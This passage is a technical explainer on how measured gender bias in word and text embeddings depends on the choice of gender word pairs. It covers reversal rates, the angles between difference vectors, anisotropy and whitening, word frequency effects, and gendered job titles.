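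The other reason is that alpha rises with the number of pairs. The following calculation is not in either paper. It uses the standardised version of alpha, which treats all pairs as having equal variance and depends only on the number of pairs and their average correlation, r:

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Solving for r gives

r = α / (k − (k − 1) α)

With k = 23 and α = 0.7, the average correlation is r = 0.7 / (23 − 15.4), or about 0.09. So 23 gender pairs can reach the accepted standard even if their scores are, on average, almost uncorrelated with each other. Ten pairs would need an average correlation of 0.19 to reach the same alpha, and two pairs would need 0.54.

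If the scores from two gender pairs follow a normal distribution centred on zero and have correlation r, the share of words whose scores reverse sign between the pairs is arccos(r) / π. For r = 0.09 that is 47%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The reversal rate for the real pairs was probably lower, since 0.7 is only the lower limit of the acceptable range.

The same formulas can also convert a reversal rate into an alpha. A reversal rate of 27.5%, the upper estimate for direct bias in the Google News embedding, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65. Ten pairs with that average correlation have an alpha of 6.5 / 6.85, or 0.95, so the gender pairs that Zhang and colleagues judged unreliable would probably have passed the other study's test easily.

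Both groups can therefore be right. Alpha indicates how reliable the total or average over all 23 pairs is. This suits a questionnaire, because psychologists use the total score. An auditor who scores jobs with (woman, man) alone is using the equivalent of one question out of 23, and alpha does not measure how reliable that single score is.

#### Why the formulas seemed to disagree

The low agreement between formulas also has a simple explanation, at least in part. Du and colleagues measured it with an intraclass correlation, which falls if one formula produces more widely spread scores than another, even when both put the words in the same order. For two formulas it equals

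2 × covariance / (variance of one + variance of the other)

In the Google News embedding, the standard deviation is 0.053 for direct bias and 0.239 for RIPA. Because these spreads differ so much, the two formulas would score only 0.42 even if they were perfectly correlated, and Du and colleagues call any score below 0.5 poor.

They suggest that the formulas "may measure very different aspects" of gender bias. But the ordinary correlations between the formulas' scores, which are unaffected by spread, were high: 0.92 for direct bias and RIPA, 0.90 for direct bias and the neighbourhood measure, and 0.84 for RIPA and the neighbourhood measure. If they used unscaled scores, as their description suggests, much of the disagreement is about the size of the numbers. That would be a good reason not to compare a RIPA score with a direct bias score, but it would be little help in judging whether a job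 comes out female or male. The evidence still suggests that the gender pair affects that direction more than the choice between direct bias and RIPA does.

### Later replications

Both studies used static embeddings, which are now outdated. Later work supports the general finding but adds few counts of reversals. *Sexism in the Judiciary* (2021) repeated the test of gender pairs on an embedding of legal texts and found that many of the pairs gave the same word different directions of bias, but it doesn't report how many. It also found that the overall result changed from a bias against women to a smaller bias against men when it used only part of its word list.

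In *[Re] Badder Seeds*, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce a 2021 study by Antoniak and Mimno, who had collected 178 gender pairs from earlier papers and found that the choice among them could greatly affect the result. They too found that bias measures were unstable when the pairs changed. Van der Wal and colleagues note that WEAT also sometimes gives contradictory results for word lists with similar meanings.

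The main contrary evidence comes from *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022). The paper accepts that earlier measures are highly sensitive to word lists, but reports that its own newer measures stay "quite stable" when the lists, the normalisation method or the distance function change. It judges stability by how well the new scores correlate with those from the default settings. Like alpha, a correlation doesn't register a shift that affects every job. The test also used only eight professions as targets. The newer measures may well be better, but this test can't show that no job reversed.

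#### Single pairs and averages in four languages

The most detailed recent comparison of single pairs with averages is in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026), which studies concreteness rather than jobs. A word is concrete if it names something people can easily perceive, so "rock" is more concrete than "justice". Guilbeault and Desikan used static embeddings in four languages to test whether female-leaning words are more concrete, first with a gender direction averaged over five pairs and then with one pair at a time. In the table, a positive correlation means that female-leaning words are more concrete.

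| Language | Average of five pairs | (woman, man) alone | Single pairs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.27 | −0.24 | 6 of 10 |
| Estonian | 0.12 | −0.05 | 7 of 10 |
| Chinese | 0.11 | 0.11 | 9 of 11 |
| Persian | 0.19 | 0.10 | 9 of 10 |

A researcher who used only the Dutch words for "woman" and "man" would have reported the opposite of the main finding, with a correlation nearly as strong. Among the exceptions in the last column, two of the Estonian pairs and one of the Chinese pairs had correlations indistinguishable from zero, so they are not clear reversals. But each language had at least one pair that clearly gave the opposite result.

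Averaging over five pairs may be enough to establish the direction of a result, but not its strength. When Guilbeault and Desikan removed each of the five pairs in turn, the correlation stayed positive in all four languages. However, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.34 in Dutch and from 0.04 to 0.17 in Chinese, depending on which pair they removed.

Averaging also fails if too many of the pairs are poor measures of gender. When Guilbeault and Desikan replaced two of the five Dutch pairs with pronouns, the correlation reversed to −0.22, because the Dutch word for "she" also means "they" and the word for "her" also means "hair".

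#### Text embedding models

There is no comparable count for text embedding models. Rakivnenko and colleagues say an "overwhelming majority" of jobs keep their direction between (woman, man) and (girl, boy) in AI21's model, which suggests that fewer than a quarter reverse. Guilbeault and Desikan scored English words in several newer models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Qwen3 Embedding, but always averaged over five pairs. They report single pairs only for other languages, and all the embeddings they used for those languages were static. The figure of roughly a quarter comes from one word2vec embedding and ten particular pairs, so an auditor of a current model would have to measure the rate for that model.

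## Why can two gender pairs give opposite answers for the same job?

Two gender pairs can give opposite answers because their words don't differ in exactly the same way. Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives one direction in the vector space and subtracting "boy" from "girl" gives another, and a job can lie on the female side of the first and the male side of the second. In the word2vec embedding that Zhang and colleagues tested, the directions for two gender pairs are typically about 60 degrees apart. At that angle, a third of randomly directed vectors would switch sides between the two pairs, slightly more than the share of jobs that did.

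### The difference vector

When all word vectors have length 1, the bias score is w · (f − m), the dot product of the job's vector and the difference between the female and male words' vectors. The score is positive if the angle between w and f − m is under 90 degrees and negative if it is over 90. Changing the gender pair affects the score only by changing f − m.

An invented two-dimensional example shows how a reversal happens. Pair A has the difference vector (0.87, 0.5), and pair B has (0.87, −0.5).

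| Job vector | Score with pair A | Score with pair B |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.087 + 0.15 = +0.24 | 0.087 − 0.15 = −0.06 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.348 + 0.15 = +0.50 | 0.348 − 0.15 = +0.20 |

The first coordinate is what the two pairs share, which we can call gender. The second is something on which they differ, such as age or formality. Both jobs have the same second coordinate, but only the first job's gender coordinate is small enough for the second coordinate to determine the direction of its measured bias.

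The same split works for any two difference vectors. Let g be half their sum, and let a be half their difference. The two scores are then w · g + w · a and w · g − w · a, which have opposite signs exactly when w · a is larger in absolute value than w · g. Weakly gendered jobs therefore reverse most easily. A clearly gendered job can also reverse, but only if it is even more strongly associated with whatever else distinguishes the two pairs.

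### Why 60 degrees means one job in three

Zhang and colleagues computed the cosine between the difference vectors of their ten gender pairs, two at a time. The average was 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. For random word pairs, the average was 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the gender pairs are far more alike than expected by chance.

If a job's vector is equally likely to point in any direction, two gender pairs whose difference vectors are 60 degrees apart will give opposite answers for that job with probability one third. In the plane that contains both difference vectors, the line at right angles to each vector separates that pair's female scores from its male ones. The two lines cross at 60 degrees and cut the plane into four wedges. The pairs give opposite answers in two of these wedges, each 60 degrees wide, which together cover 120 of the plane's 360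 degrees. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024), a text on searching large collections of vectors, uses the general result that a random plane separates two vectors at an angle θ with probability θ/180°.

The cosines vary around their average, but this has little effect on the expected reversal rate. If half of them were 0.2 and half were 0.8, the rate would be 32% instead of 33%.

The reversal rates implied by Zhang and colleagues' kappas for direct bias were 23–28%, somewhat below the third expected if job vectors pointed in random directions. This is probably because job vectors vary more than random vectors would along the direction that the gender pairs share. A more specific test also supports explaining reversals by the angle between gender pairs. Zhang and colleagues compared each of the ten pairs' difference vectors with the other nine, and found that the smaller the angle, the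 more often the two pairs agreed on the direction of a job's bias. The largest p-value across the ten pairs was 0.005, which with nine points requires a correlation of about 0.8 or more.

A job is also more likely to get opposite signs from the two pairs if its first score is close to zero. If scores follow a normal distribution around zero and the difference vectors have a cosine of 0.5, the probability of opposite signs is Φ(−0.58k), where k is the first score's distance from zero in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

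| Size of the first score, in standard deviations | Equivalent direct bias score in the Google News embedding | Chance that a second pair reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.053 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.106 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.159 | 4% |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and the results for real jobs may be a little better. Still, an auditor should probably be cautious about even a score of 0.1 in that embedding if it comes from a single pair.

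### Is RIPA an exception?

Ethayarajh and colleagues claimed that their measure, RIPA, is robust to the choice of gender pair. In the idealised formula given earlier, a job's RIPA score is a log ratio taken from the training text, times a multiplier that depends on how often the two gender words appear together. If the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen" holds exactly, the log ratio and the multiplier are both the same for (woman, man) and (queen, king), whatever the job. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore concluded that swapping these pairs would have "a negligible impact".

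The reasoning is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the pairs having "roughly the same difference vector". If they did, any measure built on that vector would be robust. Ethayarajh and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that "policewoman" minus "policeman" may not equal "woman" minus "man". This supposedly harmless swap reversed the measured bias of 28% of jobs in Zhang and colleagues' test. For randomly directed job vectors, that rate corresponds to an angle of 51 degrees between the two difference vectors (a cosine of 0.63), so they are probably far from parallel.

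The well-known result "king − man + woman = queen" doesn't show that the difference vectors are parallel. The usual analogy test computes king − man + woman and finds the nearest word other than the three inputs. "Queen" is already very close to "king", so it can be the answer even if the difference vectors point in quite different directions. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the test completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples", although the difference between "apple" and "apples" has nothing to do with gender.

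Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured the effect in the same Google News embedding. When they allowed the input words as answers, accuracy on grammatical relations such as singular and plural fell from 69% to 10%. They also compared difference vectors directly, using 40 relations with up to 50 word pairs each. Within a relation, the average cosine was 0.30 for grammatical inflections, 0.20 for facts such as countries and their capitals, and 0.03 for relations such as synonyms and antonyms. Gender pairs, with an average of 0.5, are unusually consistent by comparison, but a job's score can still change direction from one pair to another.

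Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed that WEAT results can reverse when the gender words change. With the attribute words "feminine" and "masculine", "door" scores as more male than "curtain", but with "woman" and "man" it scores as more female. They counted this against WEAT. With single gender words, however, WEAT and RIPA use the same difference vectors except for the lengths of the word vectors, so RIPA is no better protected from such reversals. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) uses RIPA but warns that the choice of pairing "can have significant effects on the scores". For each word, the paper reports the minimum, median and maximum scores over all combinations of its female and male words and ten trained embeddings.

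### From "woman" to "girl"

An obvious explanation for reversals between (woman, man) and (girl, boy) is that jobs are for adults, so "girl" and "boy" are poor words to compare them with. This can't be the whole explanation. Write c(woman) for the job's similarity to "woman", and so on. The change in the bias score is

[c(girl) − c(boy)] − [c(woman) − c(man)] = [c(girl) − c(woman)] − [c(boy) − c(man)]

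The first bracket on the right is the effect of youth on the female side, and the second is its effect on the male side. The score changes only by the difference between the two effects. If a job is 0.12 less similar to each word for a child than to the matching adult word, the effects cancel and the score stays the same.

In the invented example from the beginning, "manager" had similarities of 0.41 to "woman", 0.43 to "man", 0.30 to "girl" and 0.28 to "boy". Replacing the adult words with the child words lowers the female similarity by 0.11 and the male similarity by 0.15, so the score (female minus male similarity) rises from −0.02 to +0.02. The fact that managers are adults doesn't fully explain this reversal, because an equal drop in both similarities would leave the score unchanged.

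The same must be true of "cleaner", "accountant" and "lawyer", which Rakivnenko and colleagues also found to change from male to female in Cohere's model. When the adult words are replaced with the child words, each job's similarity to the male word falls more, or rises less, than its similarity to the female word. The algebra doesn't explain why. To find out, a tester would need to look at how people use the four words.

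### Shifts and reorderings

A new gender pair can change the scores of a whole list of jobs in two ways. It can move them all up or down together, which changes signs but not the order of the jobs, or it can move some jobs past others. Let d₁ and d₂ be the two difference vectors and w̄ the average of all the job vectors. A job's score then changes by

w · (d₂ − d₁) = w̄ · (d₂ − d₁) + (w − w̄) · (d₂ − d₁)

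The first term is the shift, because it is the same for every job. It comes from whatever the job titles have in common, such as that they all describe people. The second term differs between jobs, so only it can reorder them.

Shifting every job's score by the same amount can reverse the answer for most jobs. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with an average of +0.01 for one gender pair and −0.01 for another, while the jobs' order and spacing stay the same. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the answer reverses for 68% of the jobs. If it is 0.05, the answer reverses for only 16%. Small shifts therefore matter most in models whose scores lie close together. A large common component may also explain extreme results, such as every job in Llama-2-70b having a female score.

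If changing the gender pair shifts every job's score by the same amount, it can overturn a claim that a model associates accountants with men, because that claim depends on the sign of the score. The shift wouldn't affect a claim that the model associates accountants with men more than it does nurses, which depends only on the order of the scores. WEAT makes this second kind of claim, so a shift doesn't affect it, but a reordering can.

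A tester can distinguish a shift in scores from a reordering of jobs by computing two measures. The average change over all jobs gives the shift, and the rank correlation between the two gender pairs' scores falls below 1 only if the order changes. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Rakivnenko and colleagues report either measure. The three named reversals in Cohere's model are consistent with a shift but are too few to rule out reordering.

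How serious the problem is for the Google News embedding depends on how many of the reversals were caused by shifts. The correlation of about 0.65 between gender pairs, calculated earlier, assumes that none were. Bolukbasi and colleagues kept (she, he) fixed and compared the scores of occupations in that embedding with those in a GloVe embedding of web text, and found a rank correlation of 0.81. So if shifts played no part, changing the gender pair disturbs the order of jobs more than changing the entire embedding does. If shifts caused many of the reversals, the order is steadier than the reversal rate suggests.

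### Vectors crowded into a narrow cone

The one-in-three calculation assumed that vectors are spread evenly across all directions. In many models they aren't, which is called anisotropy. According to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), the word vectors in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and the earlier model ELMo occupy "a narrow cone in the vector space", so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity.

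Text embedding models have this property to very different degrees. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed the similarity between the vectors of single tokens (the words and word fragments in a model's vocabulary). This is close to what a tester does when entering a job title on its own. The table shows four of the models they tested.

| Model | Average similarity between tokens | Standard deviation |
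|---|---|---|
| gte-large | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 0.26 | 0.25 |

In gte-large, about 95% of token pairs have a similarity between 0.74 and 0.82. Most bias scores in that model will therefore be only a few hundredths, and a shift of 0.02 could reverse many of them.

A high average similarity shows that the vectors share a common component, but not how they vary around it. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured that variation in 19 models and called a model crowded if a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. Nine models were crowded. Eight were plain language models, and the ninth was E5-Mistral, which was trained for text similarity. The other nine models trained for text similarity were well spread. One of these, SFR-Embedding-Mistral,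 has an average token similarity of 0.68 in Chen and colleagues' measurements. So a model can have a large common component and still spread its variation evenly, although the two studies used different inputs.

The two forms of crowding affect bias scores differently. A common component adds the same amount to every score for a given pair, and this amount changes with the pair, which produces a shift. Uneven variation affects the order of jobs. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the job vectors (a table of how their coordinates vary together), the correlation between the scores from two pairs is

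r = d₁ᵀ Σ d₂ / √(d₁ᵀ Σ d₁ × d₂ᵀ Σ d₂)

If the variation is the same in every direction, r is simply the cosine between the difference vectors. Otherwise, directions with large variance count for more. Take the two-dimensional example again, with its difference vectors at 60 degrees, and suppose that the job vectors follow a normal distribution centred on zero:

| How the job vectors vary | Correlation between the pairs' scores | Jobs that reverse |
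|---|---|---|
| Three times as widely along the gender axis | 0.93 | 12% |
| Equally along both axes | 0.50 | 33% |
| Three times as widely along the other axis | −0.50 | 67% |

The difference vectors are the same in all three rows, but the reversal rate ranges from about one in eight to two in three. A pair of gender words that looks suitable in one model can therefore work badly in another. In GPT-2, an extreme case, Parupudi found that one of the 768 coordinates holds 41% of the variance, so a small accidental difference between "woman" and "man" in that coordinate could outweigh all their other differences.

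### What whitening changes

Ono and colleagues tested a correction for anisotropy called ZCA whitening. They took up to 100,000 words or sentences for each model, computed the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, and replaced every vector x with

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Subtracting μ removes the common component. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) shrinks the directions with large variance and stretches those with small variance, so that every direction has equal variance. Several transformations do this, and ZCA moves the vectors least on average.

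They applied whitening to seven models: GloVe, word2vec, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, and one version each of BERT and RoBERTa trained for sentence similarity with SimCSE. Whitening reduced the average similarity between random vectors to between 0.001 and 0.040 in every model. They then ran ten WEAT tests from Caliskan and colleagues before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it, so significance changed in 31% of them.

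That percentage is a rough guide to the size of the changes, because a small change can push a result across the significance threshold. In one race test, for example, the effect size in the BERT version of SimCSE fell only from 0.50 to 0.32, but the result was no longer significant. Other changes were much larger. Before whitening, GPT-2 associated weapons with pleasant words more than it did musical instruments (an effect size of −0.87). Afterwards the effect size was +1.05, in line with what people report. GPT-2's similarities also matched human judgements of word similarity much better after whitening, with a correlation of 0.62 instead of 0.26 on one benchmark, so its original geometry was clearly obscuring real associations.

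Three of the ten tests concern gender. In the table, a positive effect size means the model links men more with careers, mathematics or science, and women more with family or the arts. Results in bold are significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Career and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | **1.72** to **1.63** | **1.28** to **1.27** | **1.09** to **0.94** |
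| word2vec | **1.89** to **1.81** | **0.97** to 0.09 | **1.14** to 0.59 |
| BERT | **0.99** to **1.21** | **1.54** to **1.51** | 0.48 to **1.15** |
| RoBERTa | **1.44** to **1.17** | 0.03 to 0.68 | −0.28 to 0.50 |
| GPT-2 | 0.30 to 0.59 | −0.58 to 0.69 | −0.54 to 0.81 |
| SimCSE (BERT) | **1.55** to **1.12** | 0.47 to **1.18** | 0.59 to **0.98** |
| SimCSE (RoBERTa) | **1.61** to **0.99** | 0.10 to 0.52 | 0.00 to 0.70 |

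After whitening, two of the 21 gender results lost significance and three gained it. Ono and colleagues suggest that the two sign changes in GPT-2 show that severe anisotropy can invert an association. That is plausible, but neither result was significant before or after whitening, so the signs may be noise. All 21 effect sizes are positive after whitening, which is better evidence that the correction recovers a real association.

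Anisotropy can't be the only reason that whitening changes results. Word2vec was the least anisotropic of the seven models, with an average similarity of 0.059, yet two of its three significant gender results stopped being significant after whitening. RoBERTa's average similarity was 0.954, but only one of its ten test results changed. Whitening also magnifies directions in which the vectors barely vary, and some of these may be mostly noise.

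Parupudi's experiments give a reason to be cautious about correcting every model. In models with crowded embeddings, removing the ten directions with the most variance raised the average correlation between cosine similarity and human labels from 0.32 to 0.42. In models with well-spread embeddings, it lowered the correlation by 0.014 because those directions carried useful information.

Ono and colleagues added 0.001 to every variance to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, and this constant could also matter for newer models. Many text embedding models produce vectors of length 1 with 1,000 or more coordinates, so their average variance per direction can't exceed 0.001. Adding 0.001 would at least double that average and leave the whitening incomplete. Ono and colleagues didn't test how the results depend on this constant or on the choice of reference text.

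Their study kept the gender words fixed, so it doesn't show whether whitening makes reversals between gender pairs rarer. Whitening may not prevent these reversals. It centres the vocabulary or the sentences as a whole, but the average of the job titles can still lie to one side, so some shift may remain. Even in an even space, two difference vectors 60 degrees apart would give opposite answers for about a third of jobs whose vectors point in random directions. Whitening also changes the angle between the difference vectors, and a tester would have to measure whether it becomes smaller or larger.

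## What do gender words carry besides gender?

Gender words also carry information about age, family role, formality and ethnicity, and their vectors depend partly on how often people write them. If the two words in a pair differ in any of these ways, the difference affects the bias score. Some reversals may therefore correctly reflect other differences in what the words mean, while others may be errors that come from how the models learn. Researchers have found evidence of both, mostly in older models.

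### What each kind of word adds

| Kind of word | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | she, he | Very high frequency; "her" does the work of both "his" and "him" |
| Adult nouns | woman, man | Adulthood; "man" can also mean humanity |
| Sex terms | female, male | Use for animals and for exceptions, as in "male model" |
| Child nouns | girl, boy | Childhood, though people also call grown women "girls" |
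| Kinship terms | mother, father | Family role and generation |
| Casual nouns | gal, guy | Informality; "guys" can include women |
| First names | Mary, John | Ethnicity, religion and generation; some names, such as "Pat", suit either gender |

The subtraction removes any information besides gender that both words carry equally. Family roles therefore affect the score only if the two words differ in them, for example if "mother" is more closely tied to childcare than "father" is.

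Sedoc and Ungar (2019), in *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, examined what gender words carry besides gender in ELMo and BERT, which give a word a new vector in every sentence. They collected many vectors for "woman" and "man" and extracted the main direction in which these varied, which cleanly separated the two words. When they added "girl" and "boy", the main direction separated adults from children instead, and did not separate "girl" from "boy" at all. When they added "Mary" and "John" to "woman" and "man", the main direction separated names from ordinary nouns.

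These results apply to methods that pool the word vectors, not to ones that subtract within each pair first. Let g stand for gender and a for age, and suppose that

woman = a + g, man = a − g, girl = −a + g, boy = −a − g

If the age vector a is longer than the gender vector g, age accounts for most of the variation among the four vectors. Subtraction still removes age completely, because woman − man and girl − boy both equal 2g. This holds only if the difference between "woman" and "girl" equals the difference between "man" and "boy".

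Gender words may also carry associations with age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women appear younger than men in nine language models and in large collections of online images. In GPT-2 Large, the more a social category leaned towards men, the more it leaned towards old age, with a correlation of 0.87. US census data for the past decade show no correlation between the share of women in an occupation and its median age. The 0.87 figure needs some caution because GPT-2's vectors are so crowded together, but the other models and the images show a link in the same direction. Guilbeault and colleagues also cite research showing that women in universities and industry are more likely than men to be called by childlike words such as "girls".

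This could explain why "cleaner", "accountant" and "lawyer" reversed in Cohere's model. If people write "girl" about women at work more often than they write "boy" about men at work, replacing the adult words with the child words would reduce these jobs' similarity to the male words more than their similarity to the female words. Nobody appears to have tested this in that model.

Sedoc and Ungar also found that (female, male) was a poor pair for measuring gender. ELMo's vectors for "woman" and "man" separated along the main directions for "Mary" and "John" but not along those for "female" and "male". They suggest that people rarely use "male" and "female" for ordinary men and women, and instead use them for animals or to point out exceptions, but they give no counts to support this. If they are right, a phrase such as "female engineer" could move the vector for "engineer" towards "female"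 because readers expect an engineer to be a man.

Another problem with "man" is that it can also mean people in general. Guilbeault and Desikan tested a hypothesis from psychology that people think of men as generic people and of women specifically as women. In about 11 million Google images for 40,000 concepts, concepts with a stronger male lean appeared with a wider variety of objects, as the hypothesis predicts. Words and phrases with a male lean were also more abstract in all 12 language models, though the average correlation was only 0.17. A title such as "consultant" might therefore lean slightly male just because it is abstract.

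### How common the words are

Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that cosine similarity can give a nonzero gender score to a job that has no gender association in the training text. Cosine similarity divides by vector length, and in word2vec and GloVe, frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose a job's vector has length 2 and a dot product of 4 with both "she" and "he", whose vectors have lengths 4 and 5. The cosines are 4 / (2 × 4) = 0.5 and 4 / (2 × 5) = 0.4, so the job gets a female score of +0.10. RIPA, which doesn't divide by these lengths, would give it zero. If the dot products were −4 instead, the same lengths would produce a male score of −0.10.

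They thought that this problem often goes unnoticed for gender because pairs such as (woman, man) and (girl, boy) are about equally common in most texts. Counts from the English Wikipedia of 2021, which Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, published, are less even:

| Gender pair | Female word | Male word | Male uses per female use |
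|---|---|---|---|
| (she, he) | 3,517,570 | 11,815,189 | 3.4 |
| (woman, man) | 236,954 | 443,881 | 1.9 |
| (daughter, son) | 294,043 | 541,828 | 1.8 |
| (sister, brother) | 179,511 | 287,544 | 1.6 |
| (girl, boy) | 141,616 | 124,326 | 0.9 |
| (female, male) | 282,159 | 181,471 | 0.6 |

Valentini and colleagues tested whether word frequency alone can create bias by randomly shuffling all the words of Wikipedia. This kept each word's frequency but removed any real associations between words. They trained word2vec and GloVe on five shuffled copies and measured the gender bias of the vocabulary using eight female and eight male words. Frequent words still had a male bias, which grew with frequency. In GloVe, rare words had a female bias. A measure based directly on counts, using the same kind of log ratio as the idealised formula for RIPA, showed only a slight male bias that hardly changed with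 frequency.

In a companion experiment for *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word appeared a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" stayed above three million. Because the deletions were random, the typical contexts of "he" did not change. In GloVe, the scores of individual words still changed sign. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". In FastText, a relative of word2vec, every group of words leaned female once "he" was rare enough.

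Word frequency could therefore also explain the split in Cohere's model. In Wikipedia, "man" is more common than "woman", but "girl" is slightly more common than "boy". If job titles end up closer to the more common word in each pair, they will lean towards "man" in one and "girl" in the other, regardless of what is written about jobs. However, these frequency differences are much smaller than those in the experiment, and Cohere's model isn't a static embedding, so the effect on it may be negligible.

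### Word sets from published research

Many testers take their gender words from earlier papers. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. The sets cover race, social class and other concepts as well as gender, and the largest contains 1,460 words. Some papers drew on several sources:

| Source of the words | Papers |
|---|---|
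| The texts under study | 7 |
| Earlier research on measuring bias | 7 |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
| The researchers' own selection | 5 |
| Dictionaries and similar resources | 3 |
| Crowd workers | 2 |
| Population data, such as a census | 2 |

They then imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained word2vec separately on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, and measured how close each of six published sets of female words was to the average vector of a list of unpleasant words. The six sets gave similar results in the romance reviews but widely varying results in the history and biography reviews. Depending on the set, the scholar might find a large difference between the genres or no significant difference.

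The six sets differ too much to substitute for one another, as the full lists in the 2022 reproduction by van der Togt and colleagues show. One consists mainly of words such as "woman", "she" and "girls". Another includes "nun", "widow", "witch" and "governess", some of which probably appear near words about death and persecution in history books. A third contains 20 supposedly female occupations, including "nurse", "nanny" and "optometrist", and would be useless for measuring job bias because its words are chosen by assuming which jobs are female. The experiment probably overstates how much two careful testers would disagree, but all six sets came from published research.

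#### Shuffled pairs

Antoniak and Mimno also tested whether it matters how female and male words are paired. They extracted the main directions of the differences between paired words in an embedding trained on *New York Times* articles, using the ten pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues. With the original pairs, one direction dominated. After they shuffled the pairs, so that "daughter" might be matched with "he", no direction dominated, and the words at either end of the top direction no longer divided clearly by gender. A mismatched pair differs in family role or grammar as well as in gender.

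The effect of shuffling varied by word set. Shuffling the social class pairs, such as (richest, poorest), strengthened their main direction, while shuffling sets of names made no significant difference. Shuffling can't change a word-association score or a WEAT result, because both compare averages over whole word sets, regardless of pairing.

Even the correctly matched pairs reflected more than gender. The newspaper articles were from April to June 2016, during the baseball season. The words at the male end of the direction included "baseball", "pitching" and the surname of a New York pitcher. A job such as "coach" could therefore score as male in that embedding largely because of the sports coverage.

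#### What makes a word set unstable

Antoniak and Mimno trace some of the instability to poor definitions. One published set for domestic work contains "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether domestic work is associated with women would detect gender that the researchers had put into the set. Other causes are the words' frequency and part of speech, how they are paired, the size of the sets, and the similarity between the two sets. In artificial word sets from Wikipedia articles, the more similar two sets were, the less well a single direction captured the difference between them (correlation −0.67). This could be a problem for gender words, since "woman" and "man" have similar vectors.

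Van der Togt and colleagues confirmed most of these results, including the variation between female word sets and the effect of shuffling. The original code was not public, so they rewrote all of it and emailed Antoniak about missing details. They could not reproduce the vocabulary sizes. They counted 228,318 different words in the Wikipedia articles instead of 546,828, and they note that their figure is much closer to the dataset's official statistics. They also found no sign in the book reviews that greater similarity between the two word sets gives a weaker direction. The trend there was flat or slightly positive.

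### Job titles that have a gender of their own

Job titles can themselves be gendered. A tester who enters "salesman" or "saleswoman" has already specified a gender. "Salesperson" avoids this, but writers often choose it to be neutral, so it may appear in different kinds of text, such as job advertisements and company policies. Even the supposedly neutral list that Rakivnenko and colleagues used includes "maestro" and "protégé", which are masculine forms in Italian and French. Both were among the jobs most strongly associated with men in at least one model.

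In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter tested how the masculine and feminine forms of German job titles affect occupational coding, in which statisticians assign each survey answer to one of 1,286 official categories. They took 39 pairs of titles from a telephone survey, such as "Autor" and "Autorin" (male and female author), and had five embedding models find the five closest categories for each form, using seven versions of the official category texts. Depending on the model and the version, the two forms received different top-five lists in 54 to 82% of pairs. In one case, the lists for "Autor" and "Autorin" had the same first suggestion, but three of the five differed, with composers appearing only for the masculine form and editors only for the feminine.

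That percentage is a strict measure, because one different category is enough for a pair to count. Kononykhina and colleagues also checked whether the correct category was in the list. The largest gap was in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which included it for 72% of feminine titles and 54% of masculine ones. That is a difference of seven titles out of 39, and the largest of 35 comparisons, so it is weak evidence that the model favours women. The study also didn't test changes unrelated to gender, such as a plural or a spelling variant, which might alter the top five just as often. It also left out neutral forms such as "Lehrkraft" (teacher).

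Grammar and stereotype can also push in opposite directions. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT model on 508 books and learned a gender direction from words such as "king" and "queen". They entered short sentences such as the Dutch for "The woman is a plumber" and checked whether the vector for the job title lay on the female side. Many Dutch job titles have both a form with a female ending and an unmarked form, which was historically masculine but is now used for everyone. The table shows how often the title's vector lay on the female side in sentences about a woman.

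| Occupation | Unmarked title | Title with a female ending |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | 60% | 97% |
| Mostly men | 9% | 83% |

In mostly male occupations, the female ending raised the figure by 74 percentage points. For unmarked titles, the two groups of occupations differed by 51 points, so both grammar and stereotype matter. The 9% is striking because each sentence explicitly identifies the person as a woman. A gender cue in a template therefore may not be reflected in the job's vector, at least in a small model like this one.

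Klein and colleagues caution that they haven't fully separated the two influences. Some of the words they used to define the gender direction, such as "prinses" (princess), have female endings, so the direction may partly detect the ending. They also cite earlier work on German, which found that feminine job titles were more strongly associated with female words in every occupation, even those with equal numbers of women and men. An auditor who compares "Lehrerin" (female teacher) with "Ingenieur" (male engineer) would be measuring grammar as well as stereotypes about the two jobs.

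### Measurement error or a different question?

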